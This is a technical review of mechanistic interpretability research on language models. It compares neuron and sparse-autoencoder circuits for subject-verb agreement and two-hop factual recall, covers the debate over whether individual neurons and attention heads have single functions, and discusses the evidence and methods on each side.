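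Counting nodes favours the SAEs, because an error node counts as one node even though it is an entire vector. Marks and colleagues acknowledged this and repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, while removing those for the attention and MLP outputs disrupted it less.

The features also suggested an algorithm for agreement across a relative clause. Some features detect the number of the main subject and promote matching verbs. Others detect the boundary of the clause, and the model uses them to move the subject's number to the end of the clause. The circuit has 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so this outline of the mechanism leaves most of the behaviour unexplained.

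### Why neurons had looked worse

Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation vector, including the outputs of MLP blocks. In their study of the neuron basis, Arora and colleagues compared those outputs with the activations just after the MLP's nonlinearity, which are neurons in the stricter sense. They ran the benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B, using 300 pairs per task to choose each circuit and 40 held-out pairs to test it. With integrated gradients used to score both, the circuits built from activations were a hundred times smaller than those built from MLP outputs, as described earlier.

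The MLP's second matrix explains much of this difference. Suppose that a single neuron carries the subject's number. When the number changes, the neuron's activation changes by some amount δ, and the block's output changes by

δ × w_out,

which is spread over all 4,096 coordinates of the residual stream. If the spread is even and a later unit reads along the same direction, each coordinate carries 1/4,096 of the effect. Keeping 100 coordinates then preserves about 2.4% of it, and preserving half takes 2,048. A circuit of activations needs only the one neuron. The gap is smaller in practice because many neurons contribute and share the same coordinates.

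The scoring method also affected circuit size. A circuit of size k contains the k highest-scoring units, so if an important neuron has a low rank, the circuit must also include the many unimportant neurons ranked above it. Under integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. When Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP improved the circuits of MLP-output SAE features only slightly, so neurons and these features then needed circuits of similar size. The pattern was similar in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and larger dictionaries did not produce much smaller circuits.

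The weakness of integrated gradients may be limited to one version of the method or one way of scoring it. In their later work on Matryoshka attribution, Arora and colleagues scored neurons and SAE features on the same four agreement tasks, plus four arithmetic tasks. Averaged over all eight, integrated gradients was among the best methods at finding small circuits. The later study used a path between the two inputs, whereas the earlier one used a path between two sets of activations. The later study also measured how often the right verb scored higher than the wrong one, not by how much.

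The figure of 200 neurons counts a neuron separately at each token position. The test also leaves every attention head running, so these neurons don't explain how the subject's number reaches the verb. The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. When Arora and colleagues started with the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections, they had to keep about 100,000 to exceed 80% faithfulness, which is too many for anyone to read in a diagram.

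They also examined what neurons respond to in a 500-neuron circuit for sentences with a prepositional phrase. At the subject and the preposition, middle-layer neurons generally encode the noun's number. At the last token, late-layer neurons encode the form of the verb. This broadly matches the feature account from Pythia-70M. People had to read examples with the task in mind to find this match, because the automatic descriptions often missed what was relevant to the task. For instance, neuron 12056 in layer 19 has negative activations on plural subjects in English, but its automatic description for negative activations begins "direct references to objects or concepts".

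### How the subject's number reaches the verb

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, supplied the missing attention step. They studied Pythia-1B on openings such as "The key to the cabinet", which should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which should continue with "are". Let G be the average log-probability of the verb that suits the first opening minus that of the other verb. In the intact model, G is 3.48 on the first opening and −3.48 on the second. The researchers scored a circuit in two ways:

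Necessity = (3.48 − G after mean-ablating the circuit) / 3.48

Sufficiency = (3.48 − G after copying in the circuit's activations from the second opening) / 6.96.

Their final circuit has only 18 neurons and one attention head:

1. Ten neurons at the subject, in layers 1 to 12, are strongly active on plural nouns. On singular nouns they are about as active as on words that aren't nouns.
2. Head 7 of layer 13 carries the number from the subject to the last token.
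3. Eight neurons at the last token, in layers 14 and 15, affect the choice of verb. Some promote the right form and others oppose it.

Ablating this circuit lowers G to 0.76, for a necessity of 78%. Copying its activations from the other opening moves G to −2.29, for a sufficiency of 83%. A circuit with the same head and every MLP neuron in those layers and positions, about 6,000 times as many neurons, has a necessity of 83% and a sufficiency of 88%. The small circuit also works on two kinds of relative clause, sentences with nothing between subject and verb, and natural examples from Wikipedia, with necessity ranging from 67% to 86% and sufficiency from 78% to 89%. It fails on sentences with an adverb added at the end of the opening.

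Arora and colleagues suggested that gated MLPs, such as those with SwiGLU, may help make neuron circuits sparse. Pythia's MLPs aren't gated, so a sparse circuit doesn't require gating. But Yao and colleagues chose and pruned these neurons partly by hand, and they limited the circuit to one route through the model, although another head and some neurons at the preposition also carry the subject's number. They left out the first MLP block because ablating it at the subject did damage well beyond agreement, and they think it may construct the number signal that the circuit passes on.

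This study also connects the neuron account to one based on learned directions. Yao and colleagues trained a search for a direction in the head's 256-dimensional value output that would switch the verb when they swapped the output's component along it between two openings. A single direction scored about 71% on both necessity and sufficiency, slightly more than the whole head, while the other 255 dimensions had almost no effect. Unlike an SAE, the search used labelled pairs, but it also produced a direction with a function. The neurons at the subject supply the number, the head passes it along this direction, and the later neurons use it to determine the verb. The neurons and the direction are therefore parts of one mechanism, but they are not fully independent evidence for it, because the researchers picked some candidate neurons by how closely their outputs aligned with number directions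 from an earlier search.

Yao and colleagues also followed the circuit through training. Pythia-1B had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when two heads in layer 15 carried the grammatical number. By step 18,000 the head in layer 13 had become the most important, and many of the neurons had shifted to the new route. Accuracy fell only from 99.0% at step 2,000 to 94.8% at the end. None of ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end. Two models, or one model at two times, can therefore go through the same steps with different units. It is unsurprising, then, that accounts from different models describe the same steps, and this is little evidence about individual units.

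### From Dallas to Austin

The second comparison began with Anthropic's 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which used cross-layer transcoders to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for "Dallas" lead to features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model therefore appears to work out the state before answering.

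Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used RelP to score each neuron's contribution to the sum of the five highest logits and kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of the total, except for 12 that they excluded by hand. This left 257 neurons for the Dallas question. They picked 23 of these with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which match the categories in Anthropic's graph.

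| Group | Neurons | Examples of what they respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "Capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | "State" in English or several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts where a capital is about to be named |
| Say Austin | 3 | Includes words ending in "un" |

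The group names are more specific than the neurons in them. Neither neuron in the "Dallas" group is specific to Dallas, so the label describes the group's role in the chain of reasoning more than what activates its neurons.

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied each group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen for that group. Scaling any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. It is unclear why scaling the "state" group did not change the top answer. The model may not need that group, since "Dallas" and "capital" are enough to identify the answer, or other units may compensate when it changes.

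One neuron in the "say a capital" group, neuron 8079 in layer 23, had a large effect by itself. Its automatically generated description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". In most of a set of 50 similar questions, scaling its activation between zero and twice its normal value was enough to switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that the model has worked out the state internally and that this neuron helps it get from the state to the capital.

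The match between the six groups and Anthropic's graph is weaker evidence. The researchers already knew which categories to look for, and they chose 23 of 257 neurons partly because their descriptions were meaningful. The summary leaves out the other 234, or 91%. With so many neurons to choose from, someone looking for the expected categories would probably find a few candidates for each. The steering results are harder to explain by this kind of selection, although choosing a factor separately for each group gave every group several chances to succeed.

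### Grouping neurons automatically

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaced the manual selection and grouping with an automated pipeline. It traces the neurons with RelP as before, then gives each neuron two profiles on each prompt: an input profile, which estimates how much each earlier token contributed to the neuron's activation, and an output profile, which estimates how much the neuron contributed to each of the top logits.

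These profiles replace the usual evidence, which is the text around a neuron's strongest activations and the tokens its output vector directly promotes. That evidence can be too local. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. Early-layer neurons also often affect predictions at later positions, and a list of directly promoted tokens would not show those effects.

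To group the neurons, ADAG compares their profiles. Let a be the cosine similarity of two neurons' input profiles and b that of their output profiles, with negative values set to zero. On each prompt where both neurons appear, their similarity is

s = 2ab / (a + b),

and ADAG averages s over those prompts. If a is 0.9 and b is 0.1, s is only 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. This keeps neurons apart when they respond to the same words but push the output in opposite directions. With 64 groups, almost no pairs within a group had opposite effects on every logit. For standard clustering of the combined profiles, the proportion was between 10% and 23%.

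Language models then write descriptions of each group, and other models predict its profiles from the descriptions alone. ADAG keeps the descriptions whose predictions correlate best with the real profiles. On eight groups that people had already made for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions scored about the same as an expert's for inputs (0.77 against 0.78) and higher for outputs (0.81 against 0.65). The automatic system had an advantage in this comparison because it kept the best of 20 attempts for each group.

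ADAG then ran on the whole set of capital questions. On the Dallas question, most groups had little effect on the leading answers when set to zero, but a few had clear effects.

| Group set to zero | Result |
|---|---|
| None | "Austin", 96.5% |
| Capital city first token | "Texas", 93.4% |
| Dallas Texas | "Austin" falls to 52.7%; "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| Not southern capitals | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

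The first two interventions support the same two steps as the hand-made circuit. "Oklahoma" may be the start of "Oklahoma City", in which case the model is again naming another state's capital. These results are better evidence for the steps than the 23 neurons selected by hand, because nobody chose these neurons for their descriptions. They are weaker support for the six groups. ADAG put Dallas and Texas in one group, and it found a group that suppresses southern capitals, which has no counterpart among the six. The researchers also set the number of groups, and a different number could divide the neurons differently.

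### Neurons and features in the same model

Even with automatic grouping, the comparison was between neurons from Llama and features from Claude. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, compared both kinds of unit in the same model, Gemma-2-2B. They wrote 100 prompts in the style of the Dallas question, half about US states and half about other countries. GPT-5 mini described each unit from text that activated it and the tokens it promoted, then grouped units with related descriptions.

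With features from single-layer transcoders, the pipeline found a group for the unstated state or country on 97 of the 100 prompts. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activations raised it, including on prompts the model had answered wrongly. The intermediate step therefore appears in a third model.

The researchers then applied the same grouping procedure to neurons.

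| Average per prompt | Neurons | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Units examined | 148.1 | 44.6 |
| Units placed in a group | 32.1 | 26.8 |
| Share placed in a group | 21.6% | 60.2% |

On some prompts, the features included groups that the neurons lacked. On a prompt about the capital of the state containing Burlington, only the features included a group for Vermont. On the equivalent prompt for Wilmington, which is in Delaware, only the features included groups for Philadelphia and New Jersey. Neurons can therefore give a less complete account of the same computation, but these examples don't show how often this happens.

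Patel and colleagues infer that many neurons don't represent a clean concept. Part of the difference between neurons and transcoder features may come from the descriptions, since ADAG's results suggest that nearby text is often not enough to explain a neuron. Transcoders also fail to reproduce part of each MLP's output, and that part doesn't count among the ungrouped features. The neurons include everything the MLP computes, so a transcoder can look easier to interpret partly because it leaves some of this out.

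Automatic labels can also make an account look better than it is. When Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems, it produced groups such as "plus sign" and "digit tokens". Only 12 of the 1,885 groups were labelled with an arithmetic mechanism, although earlier work had found that language models add numbers by two parallel routes, one for exact single-digit sums and one for the approximate size of the answer. Yet on a sample of these graphs, a language model given a group's description could tell which of ten features belonged to the group 87% of the time. Labels for neurons and features could likewise be coherent and match each other but miss how the model reaches its answer. For the Dallas question, changing either neurons or features alters the answer as the two-step account predicts, which is stronger evidence than matching labels.

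## Does a neuron have one function or several?

Automatic descriptions usually give each neuron one label. For years, much of the field believed that one label was wrong for a typical neuron, which is why many researchers took up dictionary learning. In October and November 2026, three studies argued that one label, or a very short list of labels, is right far more often than researchers had thought.

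### The older case for several functions

The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. Olah and colleagues (2020), quoted in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, described it as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". Researchers usually explained such neurons by superposition. Anthropic (2022) wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neurons with one clean meaning seemed rare in large language models.

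Explanations of a neuron also change with the dataset, a finding that Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, credit to Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021). The two-neuron example shows how this can happen. h1 looks like a detector of A on a dataset containing only A and C, but like a detector of B on one containing only B and C. Each label fits its own dataset perfectly but misses half of what activates the neuron.

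The third piece of evidence came from OpenAI, where Bills and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL from passages that strongly activated it. They scored each description by the correlation between the neuron's real activations and those that a language model predicted from the description. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or 0.3%, had descriptions that scored 0.8 or more. Cammarata, who started the project, says that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure.

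A neuron with several functions would score badly on this test. If a simulator predicts h1 from the label "A", its predictions correlate with the real activations at only 0.5, compared with 1 for the label "A or B". But a vague description or a poor simulator also lowers the score. Feldhus and Kopf note that language models often write descriptions that are too broad, and that rounding activations to a scale from 0 to 10 loses detail. The low scores therefore showed only that the method could not describe most neurons, which may still have short descriptions.

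### Cammarata's case that the examples were misread

Cammarata helped to establish the older view and now rejects it. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both. Cammarata also withdraws the circuit that introduced superposition, in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons in the next layer. Olah and Cammarata had assumed that later neurons recovered the car from this combination, but Cammarata now says that none do, and knows of no other published circuit of the same kind.

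An experiment on InceptionV1 supports the argument. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly easy to interpret. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. If superposition were the cause of messy neurons, the smaller networks should have combined more unrelated things in each neuron. Unlike a count of messy neurons, this is evidence about why they look messy, but it comes from an image classifier, and language models have to represent much more than image categories.

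For language models, Cammarata counts poles instead of neurons, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. A SwiGLU neuron can be strongly active with either sign, and its two poles write opposite vectors. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have a single main function, though many of these also have minor offshoots. About 7% have two related functions, and Cammarata can't yet explain the other 2–4%.

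These figures describe poles, so they don't show that 90% of neurons have one function. A neuron that responded to legal text with positive activations and to recipes with negative ones would count as two poles with one function each. If 90% of poles have one main function and a neuron's two poles are independent, both poles have one main function in 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons could still have two functions, one for each pole.

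The estimate also depends on several choices, which Cammarata describes in a long note:

- **How weak an activation counts.** One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic*, but its weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. Considering only strong activations, Cammarata puts the share of poles that aren't arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, from small samples.
- **How to define a strong activation.** Suppose that a neuron exceeds half its maximum on one token in 10,000. The top 1% of its activations then includes 99 weaker ones for every one above half the maximum, so a cutoff by percentile gives a very different picture from a cutoff by strength.
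- **Which way the analyst looks.** Some apparently unrelated activations of the *Titanic* neuron occurred where "boat" was the next word. The tool had missed this because it examined only the preceding text.
- **What counts as one thing.** Closely related idioms in two languages could be one job or two.

Cammarata therefore treats 90% as a rough guide and cares more about why different things share a neuron. The proposed explanation is recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends from what it already detects to something related. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained model would find two triggers with nothing obvious in common, because only the training history connects them.

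Under superposition, any two things that rarely interfere can share a neuron, so knowing one of its triggers gives almost no information about the others. Recursive generalization implies that the triggers should be related, so a researcher who knows one can look for the others. A neuron with three related triggers would still count against the claim that neurons have one function, but it would hinder interpretability much less than a neuron with three arbitrary ones.

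### Sorting a neuron's activations into modes

Cammarata presents the essay as an informal working hypothesis. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), is more systematic. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks called experts and a router selects a few of them for each token.

The first experiment tested how many neurons the model needs at one time. In each layer, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons between them. Keeping the 320 strongest activations on each token and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

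They then defined a neuron's functions by the circuits it takes part in, not by the topics of the text that activates it. They traced which earlier neurons drove the neuron and which later neurons used its output on different occasions when it was active. They grouped similar subcircuits into modes, each of which is one proposed function.

A related method shows how such a grouping can work. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, list the earlier features and attention heads that contributed most to a transcoder feature on each input. They compare the lists S and T for two inputs by their overlap,

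|S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|,

and a clustering algorithm groups inputs with high overlap, without being told how many groups to find. If two inputs have four contributors each and share three, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. Two passages on different subjects can therefore fall in one group because the same units drive the feature, and two passages on one subject can fall in different groups.

Tigges and colleagues found that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode with far more causal effect than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. They say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but claim that a neuron's important activations serve a few functions that a short description can cover. Weighting modes by causal effect is suitable for describing typical behaviour, but it gives little weight to a function that matters greatly on a few unusual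 inputs.

AI agents then experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways.

In the detection test, a language model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95% of the time when the other passages were random text. This comparison is lenient, because even the label "animal" for a neuron that responds only to pets would separate its activating passages from random ones. A model that is 95% accurate can also raise many false alarms. If a neuron fires in one passage in 100 and the model errs 5% of the time in each direction, only about one in six of the passages it picks will activate the neuron.

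**Simulation.** Tigges and colleagues had a model predict the neuron's strong activations token by token from the description, then replaced the real values with the predictions. This reversed 73% of the restorable damage from ablating the neuron. For instance, if ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and 0.08 of that was restorable, the simulation would lower the loss by 0.058. This test is more demanding than detection because the predictions have to preserve the neuron's effect on the model, including how strongly it fires.

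In input synthesis, a model used descriptions of neurons to write text that activated them more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions therefore held for text outside the dataset, which partly addresses the finding that labels depend on the dataset. But this confirms only one function in the description. Text about Colorado could activate the Colorado neuron that strongly whether or not the neuron also responded to tornadoes.

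None of the three tests can count functions, because a description may list several. "Colorado, and occasionally tornadoes" could pass all of them.

### What a neuron writes

Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, began with the neuron's output. Their *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", because it always writes the same vector, with a strength that depends on the context. They also tested whether neurons work as detectors and steering vectors in practice.

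The direct reading of a neuron's output vector, through the unembedding matrix, ignores what later layers do with the vector. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, includes their average effect. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the measurement as a small nudge to the residual stream at layer ℓ, followed by a record of how the final stream moves. For tiny nudges this response is a matrix of slopes called a Jacobian. Averaging it over many positions and prompts gives

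J_ℓ = average of ∂r_final / ∂r_ℓ,

and the J-lens scores the tokens for a neuron with output vector w by

W_U J_ℓ w.

If no layers follow, J_ℓ is the identity matrix and the formula reduces to the direct reading. For a neuron's negative pole, every score changes sign.

This approach shows that neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes "John" both when a prompt asks about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automatic description based on what activates the neuron doesn't mention John. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it writes −w. A researcher who read w without checking the activation's sign would conclude that the neuron suppresses "John".

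Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of them, which answers an older worry that layers don't share coordinates. Facts were spread over many neurons, as earlier work had suggested, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

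The 1% figure depends on the accuracy of the J-lens. In its October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic reports that some token positions have very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average because every position has the same weight. The J++ lens, a newer version, groups activations into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. It is better at finding the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. Both versions use one fixed matrix per layer, so if a neuron's output raised a token's score in half of all contexts and lowered it equally in the others, the average effect would be zero.

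The lens may also miss some concepts. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes it as an imperfect approximation that should become useful to auditors. Viswanath quotes the researchers who introduced it as saying that it accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude, and reports that the rest has causal effects in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. That fraction is for whole activations, not single neurons' output vectors, so it can't be used to estimate how many second concepts Shone and Dunlap missed. Still, the lens's limited coverage means that a neuron with one readable concept could also be writing something the lens can't express in tokens.

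### The count depends on the sense of function

The "John" neuron has two unrelated triggers and one output. An older study would have called it polysemantic, but Shone and Dunlap count it as writing one concept. In the two-neuron example, h1 has the same ambiguity.

| Basis for counting | Functions of h1 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 2 | A and B each activate it |
| Output | 1 | It always raises the sum inside y |
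| Causal role | 1 | Removing it changes y on A only |
| Short description | 1 | "Anything except C" covers both triggers |

A and B also drive h1 through different inputs, so grouping by circuit would give two modes. Weighting the modes by their effect on y would leave only one.

All of these answers describe a network that uses superposition, since three concepts share two dimensions. Finding that each neuron writes one concept is therefore compatible with superposition. The finding does rule out a neuron whose output vector is the sum of two unrelated concept directions, which would write both concepts whenever it fires. But it gives little evidence about whether the model represents some concepts only through combinations of neurons, as the two-neuron network represents A.

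Other evidence suggests that some output vectors do contain several concepts. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) introduced ROTATE, which splits a neuron's weights into "vocabulary channels" without running the model on any text. It rotates the weights to find directions with the highest kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are extreme and the rest are close to average. Neurons with one coherent concept tend to have high kurtosis across the vocabulary because they affect a few tokens strongly. ROTATE recovered interpretable channels in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model with the "John" neuron, and in Gemma-2-2B-it. This result conflicts with the 1% figure only if the channels of a single neuron are unrelated. Related channels would look more like the offshoots that Cammarata describes.

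### Weak activations and larger models

Cammarata, and Tigges and colleagues, find that neurons are easiest to interpret when they fire strongly, but looking only at strong activations might mislead. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic designed an activation function, SoLU, to make neurons easier to interpret. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes a hypothesis that SoLU creates two tiers of features: those aligned with single neurons, which dominate whenever they are present, and others, which have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active. If ordinary models had a similar arrangement, each neuron's strongest activations would show the first tier and hide the second.

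In the ablation by Tigges and colleagues, removing the weakest activations raised the loss by 2.9%, which limits how much could be hidden in them. But that rise may not be small. In the 67-million-parameter model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a rise of 4.8%, from 2.71 to 2.84, was equivalent to losing almost three quarters of the training compute. The conversion will differ for a much larger model, but a small percentage increase in loss can represent a lot of what a model has learned.

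The result also comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The table gives the results for dense models, which have no router and use every neuron in each MLP block.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
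| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The share of neurons needed falls as models grow, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, but the number needed rises. Even if every neuron in the largest Gemma 3 model had one clear function, fully explaining a single token would require combining 286,000 of them.

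These numbers don't show how many functions each neuron has. In the two-neuron example, h1 is inactive on C but still responds to two concepts. The superposition hypothesis relies on concepts being rare, so we can't use sparse activity to distinguish it from Cammarata's view.

Using a mixture-of-experts model probably helped Tigges and colleagues. Their ablation did not touch a shared expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, inneratom-ai found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. When all the active neurons were ranked together, the model needed only 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens. The neurons looked almost as selective when the same tokens were grouped with k-means. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice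 of expert depends much less on the token itself.

Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared mixture-of-experts and dense models directly. They trained probes to detect a concept using only a few neurons. Needing fewer neurons to detect a concept is evidence that the neurons have cleaner meanings. Neurons in experts were consistently less polysemantic than those in dense models, and the gap widened as the router chose a smaller share of experts. Cammarata, by contrast, found the two kinds of model roughly similar, and the 90% estimate comes from a dense model. Probes start from concepts a researcher has chosen, while Cammarata's audits start from what each neuron does, so the two methods could give different results even on the same model. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure.

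### One concept or one short description

Much of the dispute is about what counts as a single concept. Cats and cars are one trigger if both are described as "V shape", and so are a Gospel writer and a piece of software if both are described as "John". With enough ingenuity, someone can find a property shared by almost any set of examples. "Anything except C" is a good short description of h1, but it doesn't show that A and B have anything in common.

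Researchers can also mistake one function for several. A comment on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests that a model may use concepts that people have no familiar word for. A researcher who had never studied thermodynamics might see only unrelated examples in a direction that tracks a system's entropy. A neuron that needs a long description may therefore have only one function.

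It is harder to test whether a neuron has one function or several if features are defined by what networks do. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* discusses a tentative definition from *Toy Models of Superposition*, which says a feature is any property that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. By that definition, whatever such a neuron responds to is one feature, even if it looks like a strange combination of things.

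A better test is whether the proposed concept predicts new cases. If the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes, it should respond to V-shaped objects that are neither cats nor cars, and respond less to cats drawn without the shape. The test also needs a control, because feature attribution, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. They recommend testing each explanation against a specific alternative. Here the alternative could be that the neuron responds to cats and cars as two unrelated triggers, and the V-shape explanation would have to predict the neuron's activations better than that.

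### Objections and replies

Whether a label holds up can depend on the texts used to test it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is most useful when a model meets something unexpected, and asks which texts Tigges and colleagues used. The post proposes trying the methods on patterns that a model must learn within the prompt, random words, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards (jailbreaks). Bolukbasi and colleagues raised the same concern about older models. A neuron with one mode in ordinary text might have others in a jailbreak, and an average over ordinary text would barely reflect them.

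Other critics doubt that clean neurons would bring researchers much closer to understanding a model. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and said that it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Hilton's figure concerns whole models, so it doesn't contradict an estimate about labels for single poles. Gemma 3 has 286,000 neurons per token, so researchers can label single poles accurately and still be far from understanding the whole model.

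Turner and colleagues, who work with learned features, still started from polysemantic neurons in August 2026. They write that each neuron's activation contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. The "John" neuron fits that description as well as it fits Shone and Dunlap's, because its one output serves two unrelated facts. Dictionary features are meant to separate those uses, but learned features can be polysemantic too, which is partly why Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed their clustering.

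In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects models near full capacity to pack extra concepts into the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, but not into MLP neurons. This would make both sides partly right. Linsefors argues that superposition in both places would create too much interference, and that the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the savings. Parameter decomposition also found fewer live MLP subcomponents than there are MLP neurons, when there should be more if the neurons were in superposition. That count may be too low, because the important subcomponents on each token reproduced only 11.8% of the model's training compute, and any mechanisms the decomposition missed would not be counted.

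## Does an attention head have one job?

A neuron always writes along the same vector, but the vector an attention head writes depends on the token it attends to. A head can therefore do more unrelated things than a neuron can, but researchers tend to name heads after a single job.

### What the names rest on

The name "previous-token head" applies to any head that puts most of its attention on the preceding position, whatever information it moves. A "successor head" is named for what it writes when it attends to a token, such as raising the logit of "Tuesday" for "Monday" or of "2" for "1". He, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* that successor heads also copy tokens, complete acronyms and favour larger numbers.

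A retrieval head searches the whole context for relevant content, while a streaming head mostly attends to the first token and to recent ones. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) connects this difference to the spectrum of a head's QK matrix, which indicates how many matching directions the head relies on. A spectrum with a few dominant directions is consistent with a retrieval head and a flatter one with a streaming head, but none of this evidence rules out the head having a second job.

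### Inferring a head's job from its weights

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, introduced MAPS, which looks for jobs in every head of a model without running the model on any text. It uses the same matrix that shows whether an induction head copies tokens, M = W_U W_O W_V W_E, whose entries give how much attending to a token s raises the logit of a token t. A relation R is a list of pairs such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo). A head's score for R is

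φ_R = the share of pairs (s, t) in which t is among the k tokens that M raises most for s.

For most relations k is 10, or 25 in the Llama 3.1 models, which have a larger vocabulary. Elhelo and Geva count a head as implementing a relation if its score is at least 15%, a cutoff they chose partly by comparison with randomly initialised heads. They can therefore label a head "country to capital" even if it misses 85% of the capitals.

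To compare the scores with behaviour, they ran prompts such as "This is a document about England" and checked whether "London" was among the tokens each head's output promoted most. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the two scores was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals, but only 0.36 for giving a word's last letter. Forcing each head to attend only to the word itself raised the last-letter correlation to 0.67, so part of the mismatch comes from where heads attend, which MAPS does not measure.

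They also zeroed the highest-scoring heads for each relation, up to 150 in Pythia 12B. The table gives the model's accuracy. The control tasks require other relations.

| Relation | Intact model | Its heads removed | Random heads removed | Control tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.90 |
| Year to following year | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
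| Copying | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.88 |
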